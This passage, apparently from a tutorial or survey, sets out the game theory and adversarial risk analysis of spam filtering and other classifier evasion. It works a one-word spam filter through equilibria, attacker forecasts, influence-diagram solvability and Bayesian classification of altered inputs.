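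Adversarial training fits the sequential version too, as a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss. The defender chooses parameters $\beta$, and the attacker, who knows them, adds to each input the small change $\delta$ that raises her cost the most:

$$\min_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\hat c_D\big(h_\beta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $h_\beta$ is the model's output and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Knowing the parameters helps the attacker a great deal. Rios Insua and colleagues trained a simple neural network that recognised 99% of handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell to 62% under an attack that used the network's weights to choose barely visible changes to the images.

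The zero-sum assumption can exaggerate the threat, though. Suppose a worst-case attacker can add the good word to any message or remove it. The filter that flags mail without the word would then be wrong about every message, because the attacker would add the word to spam and strip it from legitimate mail. A real spammer would gain nothing from changing legitimate mail, so the filter would still be right 36% of the time.

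### Neither agent sees the other's choice

In the simultaneous version there is no arc between $d$ and $a$. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(d^*,a^*)$ that satisfies

$$\psi_D(d^*,a^*)\ge\psi_D(d,a^*)\ \text{for all } d,\qquad \psi_A(d^*,a^*)\ge\psi_A(d^*,a)\ \text{for all } a.$$

An equilibrium may not exist unless the agents can randomise. When Dalvi and colleagues introduced adversarial classification as a game in 2004, they found equilibria too complex to compute, so they solved for one move at a time. The defender trains a classifier on clean data, the attacker finds the best attack on it, and the defender then finds the best classifier against that attack.

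Continuing this procedure with the one-word filter produces a cycle. Once the spammer adds the word to all his spam, the defender flags mail with the word and passes the rest. The spammer then stops adding the word, and the defender's accuracy falls from 64% to 28%, because she now correctly classifies only the few spam messages that contain the word naturally and the legitimate messages that lack it. Her best response is to go back to the first filter.

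In equilibrium, both agents randomise. If the spammer adds the word to a third of the spam that lacks it, spam without the word falls to 24% of all mail, the same share as legitimate mail without the word. The defender is then indifferent between flagging mail without the word and passing it. If she flags 5% of it, the spammer, whose cost of adding the word is 0.05, is also indifferent. Her accuracy at this equilibrium is 60%, so the word does not help her.

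Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, find the same need to randomise in a much larger game, where the defender may use any classifier. At equilibrium, the defender flags an input if the reward it would bring an attacker exceeds a randomly drawn threshold. The attacker roughly copies the distribution of normal behaviour, but only over the patterns that give him the highest reward. He keeps his reward even when he is caught, like the owner of a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it.

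In the Nash prediction games that Brückner and colleagues studied in 2012, the defender chooses only the parameters of one form of model, such as logistic regression. Under certain conditions, this restriction gives the game exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

If the agents do not know each other's utilities, the equilibrium approach gives both of them types. Each strategy becomes a function from an agent's own type to a choice, and a Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires every type to respond optimally:

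$$d^*(\tau_D)\in\arg\max_d\int\psi_D\big(d,a^*(\tau_A),\tau_D\big)\,\pi(\tau_A\mid\tau_D)\,d\tau_A,$$

with a matching condition for the attacker. Both agents must share the prior $\pi(\tau_D,\tau_A)$ and know that they share it. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, solve a game of this kind in which only the attacker has types. With $n$ possible inputs there are $2^n$ classifiers, but the payoffs depend only on the probability of flagging each input. That leaves $n$ numbers to choose, and Roussillon and Loiseau show that a few parameters determine all of them at equilibrium.

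Adversarial risk analysis again uses a forecast, this time one that cannot depend on $d$:

$$d^*=\arg\max_d\int\psi_D(d,a)\,\pi_D(a)\,da.$$

The defender's best rule depends on how likely she thinks a spammer is to add the word to a message that lacks it. If that probability is below 1/3, she should flag mail without the word. Between 1/3 and 8/9, she should pass everything. Above 8/9, she should flag only mail with the word, since most of it is now spam. That last rule would fail if she announced it, because spammers would stop adding the word. To form $\pi_D(a)$, she has to consider what the attacker expects her to do, which can lead to a long chain of reasoning about each other's reasoning. Banks and colleagues note that the result in this version need not match a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

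### The defender has private information

In the gray-box version, the defender knows $v$ when she chooses $d$. The attacker sees $d$ but not $v$, although $v$ may affect the outcome and both agents' utilities.

The attacker can still learn something about $v$ from $d$, because defenders with different private information may make different choices. Reversing the arc from $v$ to $d$ gives $p_A(v\mid d)\propto p_A(v)\,p_A(d\mid v)$, and he chooses

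$$a^*(d)=\arg\max_a\int\psi_A(d,a,v)\,p_A(v\mid d)\,dv.$$

Game theorists call this a signalling game. At equilibrium, the defender's choice is best for each $v$ given his responses, and his beliefs about $v$ match how she actually chooses. In adversarial risk analysis, she forecasts his response and solves

$$d^*(v)=\arg\max_d\int\psi_D(d,a,v)\,p_D(a\mid d)\,da.$$

Her forecast depends on $d$ but not on $v$, because he cannot react to something he does not see.

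Suppose half of all defenders have a secret second check that catches every message with an added word, and that adding the word lowers a spammer's payoff by 0.4. A defender with the check always announces that she will flag mail without the word. If defenders without the check always made the same announcement, the spammer could not use it to tell which kind of defender he faced. He would add the word, because getting his message through half the time is worth more to him than the 0.4 he loses.

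But if defenders without the check make this announcement only two times in three, and otherwise announce that they will pass everything, the announcement raises the probability of the check to $0.5/(0.5+0.5\times\tfrac23)=0.6$. Adding the word then succeeds 40% of the time, just often enough for the spammer to break even, so he is indifferent. If he adds it a third of the time, a defender without the check is right 60% of the time with either announcement, so she is indifferent too, and this is an equilibrium. She is no more accurate because other defenders have the check, since even if nobody had it she could pass everything and be right 60% of the time. With adversarial risk analysis she would not need to work out the equilibrium, only to estimate how likely he is to add the word after her announcement and compare this with 1/3.

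### Testing whether backward solution works

A two-agent diagram can be solved backwards only if some decision can be solved before the others. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) shows how to check this from the graph alone, without probabilities or utilities. An earlier version (Koller and Milch, 2001) contains the proofs and examples. A decision rule specifies what an agent does for each thing she might observe. One decision *strategically relies* on another if the agent making the first needs to know the rule for the second to find her own best rule.

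To test whether decision $D$ relies on decision $D'$, one adds an extra parent $\Pi_{D'}$ to $D'$ to represent the rule behind it. In the notation of Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, $D$ relies on $D'$ if

$$\Pi_{D'}\not\perp U_D\mid D,\mathrm{Pa}_D,$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the owner of $D$ observes and $U_D$ is the part of her utility that $D$ can affect. In words, $\Pi_{D'}$ could still give her information about her utility after she has taken account of her own choice and everything she observed.

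Two rules determine whether information can pass along a path in the graph. If the path follows a chain of arrows through a node, it is blocked when she knows that node's value. If two arrows on the path point into the same node, the path is open only if she knows the value of that node or of something downstream of it. For example, in the contest whose prize depends on two coin spins, the spins are independent, but someone who knows the prize can learn about one coin from the other.

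In the sequential version, the attacker sees the learner's fixed model $d$ before he acts. Her rule for choosing $d$ can affect his utility only through $d$, which he already knows, so his decision does not rely on hers. Her decision relies on his, because she chooses first and his attack affects the labels her model will assign. Since only her decision relies on the other's, the game can be solved backward, by finding his response to each model and then her choice of model.

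In the general two-agent diagram, the defender sees only $x'$ and the attacker has not seen her rule. His decision relies on hers because the label she assigns affects his utility and he does not know it in advance. Her decision also relies on his, even though she sees the altered message. Arrows from the original features $x$ and the attack $a_O$ meet at $x'$, so knowing $x'$ opens the path from his rule to $x$ and on to the true label $y$. For example, the good word suggests legitimate mail if spammers rarely add it, but spam if they nearly always do. Because each decision relies on the other, neither can be solved first, and the backward solution fails.

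Koller and Milch's card game has the same structure. One player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. To judge what the bet reveals about the card, the second player must know which cards the first player bets on. Likewise, a spammer always sends his message before the filter labels it, but that order doesn't settle whether the diagram can be solved backwards. The solution depends on whether he knew the filter's rule.

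The private-information version also fails the test. The attacker sees $d$, which has arrows from both $v$ and her decision rule, so he needs to know her rule to work out what $d$ reveals about $v$. The test detects every dependence, but it can also report one that particular probabilities and utilities cancel out.

When decisions rely on each other in a cycle, Koller and Milch's algorithm solves that group together as a smaller game and then works backwards from group to group. This can greatly reduce the computation. In their example of landowners building along a road, the standard method needs a table with about $4.7\times10^{27}$ entries for four owners, while their algorithm handled 34 owners in 1 hour and 21 minutes. It does not reduce the computation for a single filter and a single evasion attack, because both decisions belong to the same group.

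Adversarial risk analysis avoids the cycle by turning the attacker's decision into a chance node. The defender is then the only decision maker in her diagram, so she can solve it backwards in all three versions, but she has to supply a forecast of the attacker's decision.

### The dispute over common knowledge

Rios Insua and colleagues argue that assuming common knowledge is unrealistic in security because attackers hide what they want and what they know. Banks and colleagues add that people often do not behave as game theory predicts, that equilibria can be sensitive to small errors in the inputs, and that assuming a ruthless opponent leads to expensive defences. They also note that a game may have several equilibria and no clear way to choose between them.

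Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, give a simple example of that last problem. A defender decides whether to carry out a threat of retaliation while an adversary decides whether to attack, and retaliation after an attack is disastrous for both. The game has two equilibria without randomisation. In one, the defender is committed to retaliating and the adversary stays away. In the other, the adversary attacks and the defender backs down. If each side plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, the adversary attacks and the defender retaliates. An information arc removes the ambiguity because an adversary who can see that the defender is committed stays away.

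Banks and colleagues accept that none of these objections is decisive. Harsanyi and Roger Myerson criticised the Bayesian approach to games on which adversarial risk analysis builds. The main argument for equilibrium and worst-case methods is that they can guarantee a minimum level of performance without depending on a subjective forecast of the attacker's choice, which may be wrong. In Roussillon and Loiseau's game, the defender's equilibrium strategy maximises her average payoff against the worst attacks, so attackers who behave unexpectedly cannot reduce her average payoff below that level.

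That guarantee relies on the game being effectively zero-sum. Apart from false alarms, which the attacker cannot influence, his gain is the defender's loss. Other equilibria may not offer this protection. In the simultaneous spam game, for example, the defender flags 5% of mail without the word and expects to be right 60% of the time. If spammers ignore their costs and always add the word, her accuracy drops to 58.8%, whereas letting all mail through would have guaranteed her 60%.

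The methods also differ in how much the agents must know. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires a shared prior. The sequential solution only requires the defender to know the attacker's utilities and probabilities, and the attacker needs to know nothing about hers. A worst-case method requires even less, just a list of the attacks he could make. Much of the criticism of common knowledge therefore does not apply to adversarial training. The stronger objection to adversarial training is that it is too pessimistic. Dritsoula and colleagues raise this objection, and it is consistent with the rise in error that Benfield and colleagues found when they gave the simulated attacker too much power.

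For the announced filter, the best choice depends on how much the defender trusts her estimate of $q$. A defender who plans for the worst case passes everything and is right 60% of the time, whatever spammers do. A defender who estimates $q$ at 0.1 flags mail without the word and expects to be right 68.4% of the time. Her estimate doesn't need to be precise, because flagging is better whenever the true value is below 1/3. But if every spammer adapts, she is right only 36% of the time. Compared with the guaranteed 60%, she can gain at most 12 percentage points and lose as many as 24. Flagging only one in eight of the messages without the word reduces this risk, guaranteeing 57% accuracy but limiting her gain to 1.5 points.

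## How the defender forecasts the attack

The defender's best filter depends on $q$, the probability that a spammer adds the good word to a message that lacks it. She could guess $q$ directly, but she often knows more about a spammer's incentives than about his behavior. For example, she may have a fair idea of what he earns when a message gets through and what it costs him to rewrite one. In adversarial risk analysis, she uses this knowledge to estimate $q$ by solving his decision problem as she imagines it.

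### The attacker's problem as the defender sees it

For an attacker with a spam message $x$, the filter's label is a chance node. Let $p_a$ be his probability that the filter flags the message after attack $a$, and let $u_A(\text{flag},a)$ and $u_A(\text{pass},a)$ be his utilities in the two cases. His expected utility is

$$\psi_A(a)=p_a\,u_A(\text{flag},a)+(1-p_a)\,u_A(\text{pass},a),$$

and he picks the attack that makes it largest. Leaving the message alone counts as one of the attacks. He may be unsure of $p_a$ himself, but in the model of Naveiro and colleagues only the mean of that uncertainty affects his choice, because the formula is linear in $p_a$.

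The defender replaces his utilities and $p_a$ with random quantities, $U_A$ and $P_a$:

$$A^*(x)=\arg\max_a\big[P_a\,U_A(\text{flag},a)+(1-P_a)\,U_A(\text{pass},a)\big],\qquad p(a\mid x,\text{spam})=\Pr\big(A^*(x)=a\big).$$

The second expression is her forecast. It rarely has a simple formula, so she estimates it by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of $K$ rounds she draws one set of utilities and beliefs, which describes one possible attacker, and finds that attacker's best attack $A_k^*(x)$. Her estimate is the share of rounds that each attack wins:

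$$\hat p(a\mid x,\text{spam})=\frac{\#\{k:A_k^*(x)=a\}}{K}.$$

The estimate converges to the true forecast as the number of rounds $K$ grows. With few rounds, an attack may never win by chance, and the defender would never suspect it because its estimated probability would be zero. To avoid this, Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding 1 to each attack's count and dividing by $K$ plus the number of attacks.

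*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) applies the same method to network intruders. The defender is unsure where the intruder thinks the protections are, so she draws his beliefs from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities) and computes his best policy for each draw. She then places the real protections to minimise his average success.

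### A forecast for the one-word filter

Suppose a spammer gains utility 1 if his message passes and 0 if the filter flags it. Adding the good word lowers his utility by $b$. He believes that the filter flags mail like his with probability 0.9 without the word and 0.2 with it. His expected utility is therefore 0.1 if he leaves the message alone and $0.8-b$ if he adds the word, so he adds it if $b$ is below 0.7. The defender knows all of this except $b$, which she thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She therefore forecasts that he adds the word with probability $q=0.7$. A simulation with 1,000 draws of $b$ would usually come within 0.03 of this figure.

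If the defender had used the average cost, 0.5, instead of the distribution, she would have concluded that the attacker always adds the word. When neither agent sees the other's choice, that mistake would lead her to flag mail with the word, whereas with a forecast of 0.7 she would pass everything.

The defender's uncertainty about the attacker's beliefs matters less here. Suppose she thinks he could put his probability of being flagged anywhere from 0.8 to 1 without the word and from 0 to 0.4 with it. Adding the word still lowers that probability by 0.7 on average, and because the cost is uniform, $q$ is still 0.7.

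### Distributions for gains, costs and beliefs

Naveiro and colleagues use richer distributions for their spam filter with 54 words, where the attacker may add at most one word to each message.

| Unknown quantity | Distribution | Setting in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the spam passes | gamma | mean 5, variance 0.01 |
| Loss if the filter flags it | gamma, with a minus sign | mean 5, variance 0.01 |
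| Cost $B$ of adding a word | left to the application | uniform from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Risk proneness $\rho$ | uniform over positive values | uniform from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Believed probability of being flagged | beta | mean $r$, variance a fraction $k$ of its maximum |

A gamma distribution covers the positive numbers, and its mean and variance determine it completely, so the defender needs only a best guess and a measure of how wrong that guess might be. The published general description gives the distribution's second parameter as a rate, but the experiment's value of 0.002 makes sense only as a scale, because as a rate it would imply an average gain of 1.25 million.

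If $Y$ is the attacker's gain or loss and $B$ is his cost, his utility is $\exp(\rho(Y-B))$. A positive $\rho$ makes him risk-prone, so he prefers a gamble to a certain payment equal to its average. With $\rho=0.5$, an even chance of winning 5 or losing 5 is worth as much to him as a certain gain of about 3.6. If adding a word costs 0.5, the cost multiplies his expected utility by $e^{-0.25}\approx0.78$, so he adds the word only if it raises his expected utility before costs by at least 28%.

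Read literally, the published routine draws new values of the gain and $\rho$ for each attack it compares. Both are traits of the attacker, so the defender should draw them once per round. Otherwise the routine tends to choose the attack with the highest draw of $\rho$, regardless of the attack's merits, because $e^{5\rho}$ rises from 7.4 to 20.1 as $\rho$ goes from 0.4 to 0.6.

For the believed probability of being flagged, the defender chooses a mean $r$ and a variance $v$. The parameters of the beta distribution follow:

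$$\delta_1=\left(\frac{1-r}{v}-\frac1r\right)r^2,\qquad \delta_2=\delta_1\left(\frac1r-1\right).$$

A large variance would give the distribution peaks near 0 and 1 and little in between, which would mean that the attacker is probably almost certain one way or the other. Naveiro and colleagues rule this out by requiring

$$v\le\Delta=\min\left\{\frac{r^2(1-r)}{1+r},\ \frac{r(1-r)^2}{2-r}\right\},$$

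which keeps both parameters at 1 or above. They set $v=k\Delta$ and vary $k$ from 0.01 to 0.9, with higher values for a defender who knows less about the attacker.

The mean $r$ is the hardest number to justify. As a heuristic, Naveiro and colleagues set $r$ to the probability that the altered message is spam, counting every spam message that could have led to it. In the one-word filter this gives $0.40/0.76\approx0.53$ for a message with the word and $0.36/0.60=0.6$ for one without. The heuristic counts spam that originally lacked the word in both figures, as if every spammer had added the word in the first case and none had in the second. It also uses the probability that a message is spam as the probability that the filter flags it, although under 0-1 utility a filter flags every message whose probability of being spam is above one half.

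These choices change the forecast a great deal. With the heuristic means and very little variance, adding the word lowers the believed probability of being flagged by only 0.07. With the other assumptions of the one-word example unchanged, $q$ falls from 0.7 to about 0.07. When $k=0.5$, $q$ rises to about 0.15 because the larger variance produces more draws in which the word looks well worth its cost. It also produces draws in which the word looks harmful, but in those the spammer does nothing.

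Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks: A Bayesian Approach*, extend the model to several classes, such as trojans, adware, viruses and harmless programs. They scale the attacker's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and give each a beta distribution. A defender who knows only how the attacker ranks the outcomes can draw utilities at random and discard every draw that breaks the ranking. They model the attacker's beliefs with another heuristic, which averages the classifier's probabilities over plausible original instances and adds some variance.

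### What he thinks she will do

Both heuristics avoid the regress that arises when the attacker cannot see the filter, because each agent must then reason about the other's reasoning.

Rios and Rios Insua (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, write the defender's forecast as a series of nested decision problems. To forecast the attack, the defender needs distributions for the attacker's utilities, his outcome probabilities and his forecast of her decision. She can assess the first two herself. For the third, she solves her own problem as he would see it, using the utilities, outcome probabilities and attack forecast that he attributes to her. Finding that attack forecast requires the same analysis one level deeper.

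The defender should stop when she has no information with which to model the next level. She then assigns a distribution directly to the missing forecast, using a noninformative one, such as a uniform distribution, if she knows nothing about it. She must also test whether her recommended decision is sensitive to this distribution. If it is, she needs more intelligence before she can rely on the decision.

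The scheme resembles level-$k$ reasoning, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in the 1990s as a model of how people play games. A level-0 player does not reason about the opponent, and a player at any higher level responds to an opponent one level below. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) describes the decision maker as trying to think one level deeper than her opponent. In level-$k$ reasoning, the number of levels depends on how sophisticated she thinks he is, whereas in adversarial risk analysis it depends on how much she knows. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. This supports stopping early against human attackers, though an attacker could have software do the reasoning.

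Rios and Rios Insua illustrate the procedure with an agency that must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. The agency thinks a hijacking threat has an 80% chance of coming from a sophisticated group, which would analyse the agency's problem, and a 20% chance of coming from a group whose reasoning it knows nothing about. For the sophisticated group, the agency stops the recursion by placing a uniform distribution over the hijacking probability that the group thinks the agency uses. Solving the agency's problem for many draws from this distribution gives the probability that the group assigns to meeting marshals. Because the agency does not treat this number as exact, it puts a beta distribution around it. For the other group, it directly assigns a distribution in which marshals are likely.

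In 10,000 draws, hijacking was the best choice for the sophisticated group 84% of the time and for the less sophisticated group 39% of the time. The combined forecast probability of a hijacking attempt is $0.8\times0.84+0.2\times0.39=0.75$. At that probability, the expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them. Given the agency's utilities, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 0.31, so they would still be the better choice if every threat came from the less sophisticated group, where the probability is 0.39.

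The one-word filter is much less stable. Suppose the spammer cannot see the filter and assumes that the defender wants to maximise accuracy. The defender closes the recursion by supposing that he considers every value of her forecast $q$ equally likely. She would flag mail without the word if $q$ were below 1/3, and mail with it if $q$ were above 8/9. He therefore thinks the filter flags his message with probability 1/3 without the word and 1/9 with it. Adding the word lowers this probability by 2/9, so with costs uniform between 0 and 1 her forecast is $q\approx0.22$.

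One level deeper, the attacker works out the 0.22 for himself. Since it is below 1/3, he expects the defender to flag mail without the word, so he adds the word whatever the cost, and $q=1$. At the next level he expects her to have forecast $q=1$ and to flag mail with the word, so he leaves his messages alone, and $q=0$. The forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 with each further level. Stopping at any level would be arbitrary, and the sensitivity test correctly shows that the defender does not know enough. Placing some uncertainty around each computed forecast, as in the marshals example, would reduce the swings, but she would have to decide how much.

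The equilibrium approach avoids the regress by assuming a shared prior. An information arc from the filter to the attack also removes the regress, because a spammer who can see the filter does not have to guess what the defender expects him to do.

If the defender has private information, the regress returns, but modelling the attacker's beliefs can give her an advantage. In another example from Rios and Rios Insua, a defender has divided her resources equally between two sites, and a site's probability of surviving an attack equals its share of those resources. The attacker sees her move resources from the first site to the second but does not know the original split. She believes he overestimates how much she had at the first site, and she ends the regress with a rule of thumb.

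The defender's best decision is to move 15% of her resources from the first site to the second. She forecasts that the attacker will then attack the second site with probability 0.94, which gives her a 63% chance of surviving the attack, compared with 50% if she moves nothing. But if he knows the original division, he will attack the first site, and her chance will be only 35%.

### Where the distributions come from

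Harsanyi objected that the Bayesian approach to games gave no sound way to assess probabilities for an opponent's actions. Adversarial risk analysis replaces this one difficult assessment with several others, which helps only if those are easier. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Insua, Banks and colleagues (2021) argue that they are easier, because experts can assess an adversary's aims and beliefs separately and a model of the adversary's reasoning can combine their answers. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) combine the separate assessments with discrete choice models, which predict how likely people are to pick each option, and illustrate the method with behavioural experiments.

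A defender with records of past attacks can also count them. If she starts with a count of 1 for each option and then sees 14 of 20 spammers add the word, her forecast probability that the next spammer adds it is $(14+1)/(20+2)\approx0.68$. But she usually cannot tell an added word from one that was already there. The counts also describe spammers who faced her old filter. If she changes the filter, their costs may stay the same while their best attacks change, which is a good reason to model the costs.

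Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, try to infer the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and objective from observed attacks by searching for the combination that best reproduces what the attacker did. They prove that for linear models the answer is not unique, because given any attack and any two of these traits, some version of the third makes that attack optimal.

The one-word filter has a similar ambiguity. A forecast of 0.7 fits spammers who have costs between 0 and 1 and think the word lowers their chance of being flagged by 0.7. It fits equally well if they have costs between 0 and 0.5 and think the word lowers that chance by 0.35. The forecasts for these two groups differ only when the filter changes. If both groups come to think that the word lowers their chance of being flagged by 0.2, the first will add it 20% of the time and the second 40%.

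In experiments with linear models, Choi and colleagues reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly but often learned little about the attacker. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no improvement on the initial guess, recovery of the attacker's capabilities fell from 1.00 with two features to 0.07 with sixteen, even though the method had partial information about those capabilities. They learned much more from models with squared terms and products of features, because the best attack on such models varies from one input to another. On synthetic data, the method recovered capabilities and objectives almost perfectly. Recovery of the attacker's knowledge levelled off at about 0.5 with twelve features, and raising the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 hardly helped.

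Inferring the attacker imperfectly did little harm to the defence. In tests where knowing the true attacker would have improved the defence noticeably, training against the inferred attacker usually gave 90% to 100% of that improvement. With a linear model of handwritten digits it gave 95% to 97%, although the method had learned almost nothing about what the attacker knew. These results assume that the defender knows the general form of the attacker's problem and has the original of every altered input. A spam filter seldom has those originals. The method also returns a single attacker, so to make a forecast the defender would still need a distribution over the many attackers who fit the data equally well.

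### Attackers who do not maximise

A real spammer may be careless, follow habit or settle for an attack that is good enough. Rios and Rios Insua defend the assumption that the attacker maximises in the case of terrorism, citing research that finds terrorists tend to direct limited resources where they can do serious damage with a high chance of success. They add that the defender can put a different optimising model in the attacker's diagram without changing the rest of the method.

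Small departures from maximising may not affect the forecast much. Suppose the spammer in the one-word example tosses a coin whenever his two options differ by less than 0.1. He always adds the word if the cost is below 0.6, never adds it above 0.8, and adds it half the time in between, so $q$ is still 0.7. If he never adds the word in that middle range, $q$ is 0.6, and if he always adds it there, $q$ is 0.8.

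In other models, the probability of an attack rises with its expected utility for the attacker. Paté-Cornell and Guikema made the probability proportional to the expected utility, using point estimates of the attacker's utilities and probabilities. At a cost of 0.5, adding the word has expected utility 0.3 and leaving the message alone has 0.1, so their rule gives adding it a probability of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected utility would add it every time. Under the proportional rule, the attacker sometimes picks the worse option, whereas adversarial risk analysis uses random utilities because the defender does not know which option is better for the attacker.

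A defender who allows for an attacker's mistakes must also decide what kind to expect. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) tests a defence designed for one kind of noisy attacker against several others. One accepts any attack close enough to the best, another makes errors with a different distribution, and a third assumes the defender chooses at random. In the one-word example, the third attacker would think the filter as likely to flag his message with the word as without it. He would see no benefit to justify adding the word, so $q$ would be 0.

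Banks and colleagues handle this uncertainty by assigning a probability to each kind of attacker. In their example, they assign one third each to an attacker who seeks an equilibrium, one who does not reason strategically and one who responds to a non-strategic defender. If the defender thinks 80% of spammers behave like the maximiser in the one-word example and the rest never alter their messages, her forecast probability that a spammer will alter a message is $0.8\times0.7=0.56$.

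## Classifying inputs that may have been altered

Once the defender has a forecast of the attack, she can return to her own decision. She has to label an incoming message $x'$ without knowing whether a spammer has altered it. She trusts her training data, so what she learned from them about unaltered mail still holds, but the mail she receives may differ from what people originally wrote.

Naveiro and colleagues derived a rule for this problem that accounts for every original message that could have led to the one received. Gallego and colleagues generalized the rule to more kinds of classifier and to more than two labels.

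### Summing over the possible originals

The defender wants the label with the highest expected utility given what she received:

$$y_D^*(x')=\arg\max_{y_D}\sum_y u_D(y,y_D)\,p(y\mid x').$$

She cannot estimate $p(y\mid x')$ directly, because her training data contain no altered messages. But she can use the data to estimate how common each label is, $p(y)$, and how often a message with that label originally has features $x$, $p(x\mid y)$. By Bayes' rule, $p(y\mid x')$ is proportional to $p(y)\,p(x'\mid y)$, where $p(x'\mid y)$ is the probability that a message with label $y$ arrives as $x'$. She can ignore the constant of proportionality, since it is the same for every label.

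Several originals may arrive as the same $x'$. Let $\mathcal{X}'$ be the set of all of them, including $x'$ itself, which arrives unchanged if the attacker does nothing. For each original, the defender multiplies its probability by her forecast probability that the attacker would turn it into $x'$, and adds up the results:

$$p(x'\mid y)=\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}'}p(x'\mid x,y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

An attack always has the same effect on the same input, so $p(x'\mid x,y)$ is the total forecast probability of the attacks that turn $x$ into $x'$.

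The attacker in Naveiro and colleagues' model leaves legitimate mail alone. For legitimate mail the sum therefore has only one term, the message as it arrived, and the defender chooses the label $y_D$ that maximises

$$u_D(\text{spam},y_D)\,p(\text{spam})\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}'}p(x'\mid x,\text{spam})\,p(x\mid\text{spam})\;+\;u_D(\text{legit},y_D)\,p(\text{legit})\,p(x'\mid\text{legit}).$$

This amounts to a threshold. She flags the message if

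$$\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}'}p(x'\mid x,\text{spam})\,p(x\mid\text{spam})>\frac{u_D(\text{legit},\text{pass})-u_D(\text{legit},\text{flag})}{u_D(\text{spam},\text{flag})-u_D(\text{spam},\text{pass})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{legit})\,p(x'\mid\text{legit})}{p(\text{spam})}.$$

The left side is the probability that a spam message arrives in this form. The first fraction on the right compares the utility lost by flagging a legitimate message with the utility lost by missing a spam message, and it equals 1 under 0-1 utility.

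The attacker affects this rule only through the weights $p(x'\mid x,\text{spam})$. If the defender is sure that he alters nothing, the sum reduces to $p(x'\mid\text{spam})$ as estimated from clean data, and the rule becomes the ordinary one. If she knows his utilities and beliefs exactly, every weight is 0 or 1, and Gallego Alcalá shows that the rule then becomes the one Dalvi and colleagues proposed in 2004. If the attacker also alters legitimate mail, a second sum, with its own forecast, replaces $p(x'\mid\text{legit})$.

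The number of terms depends on what the attacker can do. If he can add at most one word, a message that contains $m$ of the filter's words has $m+1$ possible originals: the message itself and the $m$ versions with one of those words removed.

### The one-word filter under attack

In the one-word filter, the defender's model of the spammer led her to forecast that he adds the good word to 70% of the spam that lacks it, so $q=0.7$. A spam message that arrives with the word may have contained it from the start, which has probability 0.1, or the spammer may have added it, which has probability $0.9\times0.7=0.63$. Spam therefore arrives with the word 73% of the time. Multiplying by the share of each kind of mail gives a new joint distribution:

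| | Arrives with the word | Arrives without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.292 | 0.108 |
| Legitimate | 0.360 | 0.240 |
| Probability of spam | 0.45 | 0.31 |

On clean mail, the probability of spam was 0.1 with the word and 0.6 without it. After the attack, however, a message without the word is more likely to be legitimate than one with it, because most spammers would have added the word.

Both probabilities are below one half, so under 0-1 utility the defender passes everything and classifies about 60% of messages correctly. A defender unaware of the attack still flags mail without the word, and classifies about 47% correctly. Taking the attacker into account gains 13 percentage points here, but only because the defender stops filtering and so catches no spam.

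The word becomes useful again with other utilities. Suppose missing a spam message loses the defender twice as much utility as flagging a legitimate one. She should then flag any message whose probability of being spam is above 1/3, so she flags mail with the word and passes mail without it, which is the opposite of what the unaware filter does. If flagging a legitimate message loses 1 unit of utility, her average loss is 0.576 per message, compared with 0.8 for passing everything and 0.824 for the unaware filter.

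All of this depends on the forecast. The table gives the accuracy of the three rules that can be best under 0-1 utility, for different shares of spammers who actually add the word.

| Rule | Best if $q$ is | Nobody adds it | 70% add it | All add it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag mail without the word | below 1/3 | 72% | 47% | 36% |
| Pass everything | between 1/3 and 8/9 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Flag mail with the word | above 8/9 | 28% | 53% | 64% |

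A defender who is certain of an attack that never comes classifies only 28% of clean mail correctly, 44 points below the ordinary filter. The ordinary filter loses only 36 points when every spammer attacks. The defender's loss is smaller if she is less confident, falling to 12 points when she puts the probability of an attack at 0.7 and nobody attacks.

Small errors in the forecast usually matter little, even when they change the decision, because near a threshold the two options are almost equally good. In the example where missed spam counts twice as much, a forecast of 0.65 would lead the defender to flag everything instead of only the mail with the word. If the true figure is 0.7, her average loss rises only from 0.576 to 0.6.

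She can also check the forecast against her unlabeled incoming mail. If spam still makes up 40% of mail, the share of messages that arrive with the word is $0.40+0.36q$, or 40% if nobody adds the word, 65% if $q=0.7$ and 76% if everyone adds it. A defender who was certain of an attack but found the word in only 40% of her mail would have good reason to switch back to the ordinary filter.

### Averaging over the originals

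Naveiro and colleagues' rule requires $p(x\mid y)$, so it works only with a generative classifier, one that models how the features of each class arise. Logistic regression and most neural networks are discriminative. They estimate $p(y\mid x)$ directly and provide no distribution of features. Gallego and colleagues therefore base their rule on $p(x\mid x')$, the probability that the original was $x$ given that the defender received $x'$:

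$$y_D^*(x')=\arg\max_{y_D}\sum_y u_D(y,y_D)\sum_x p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid x').$$

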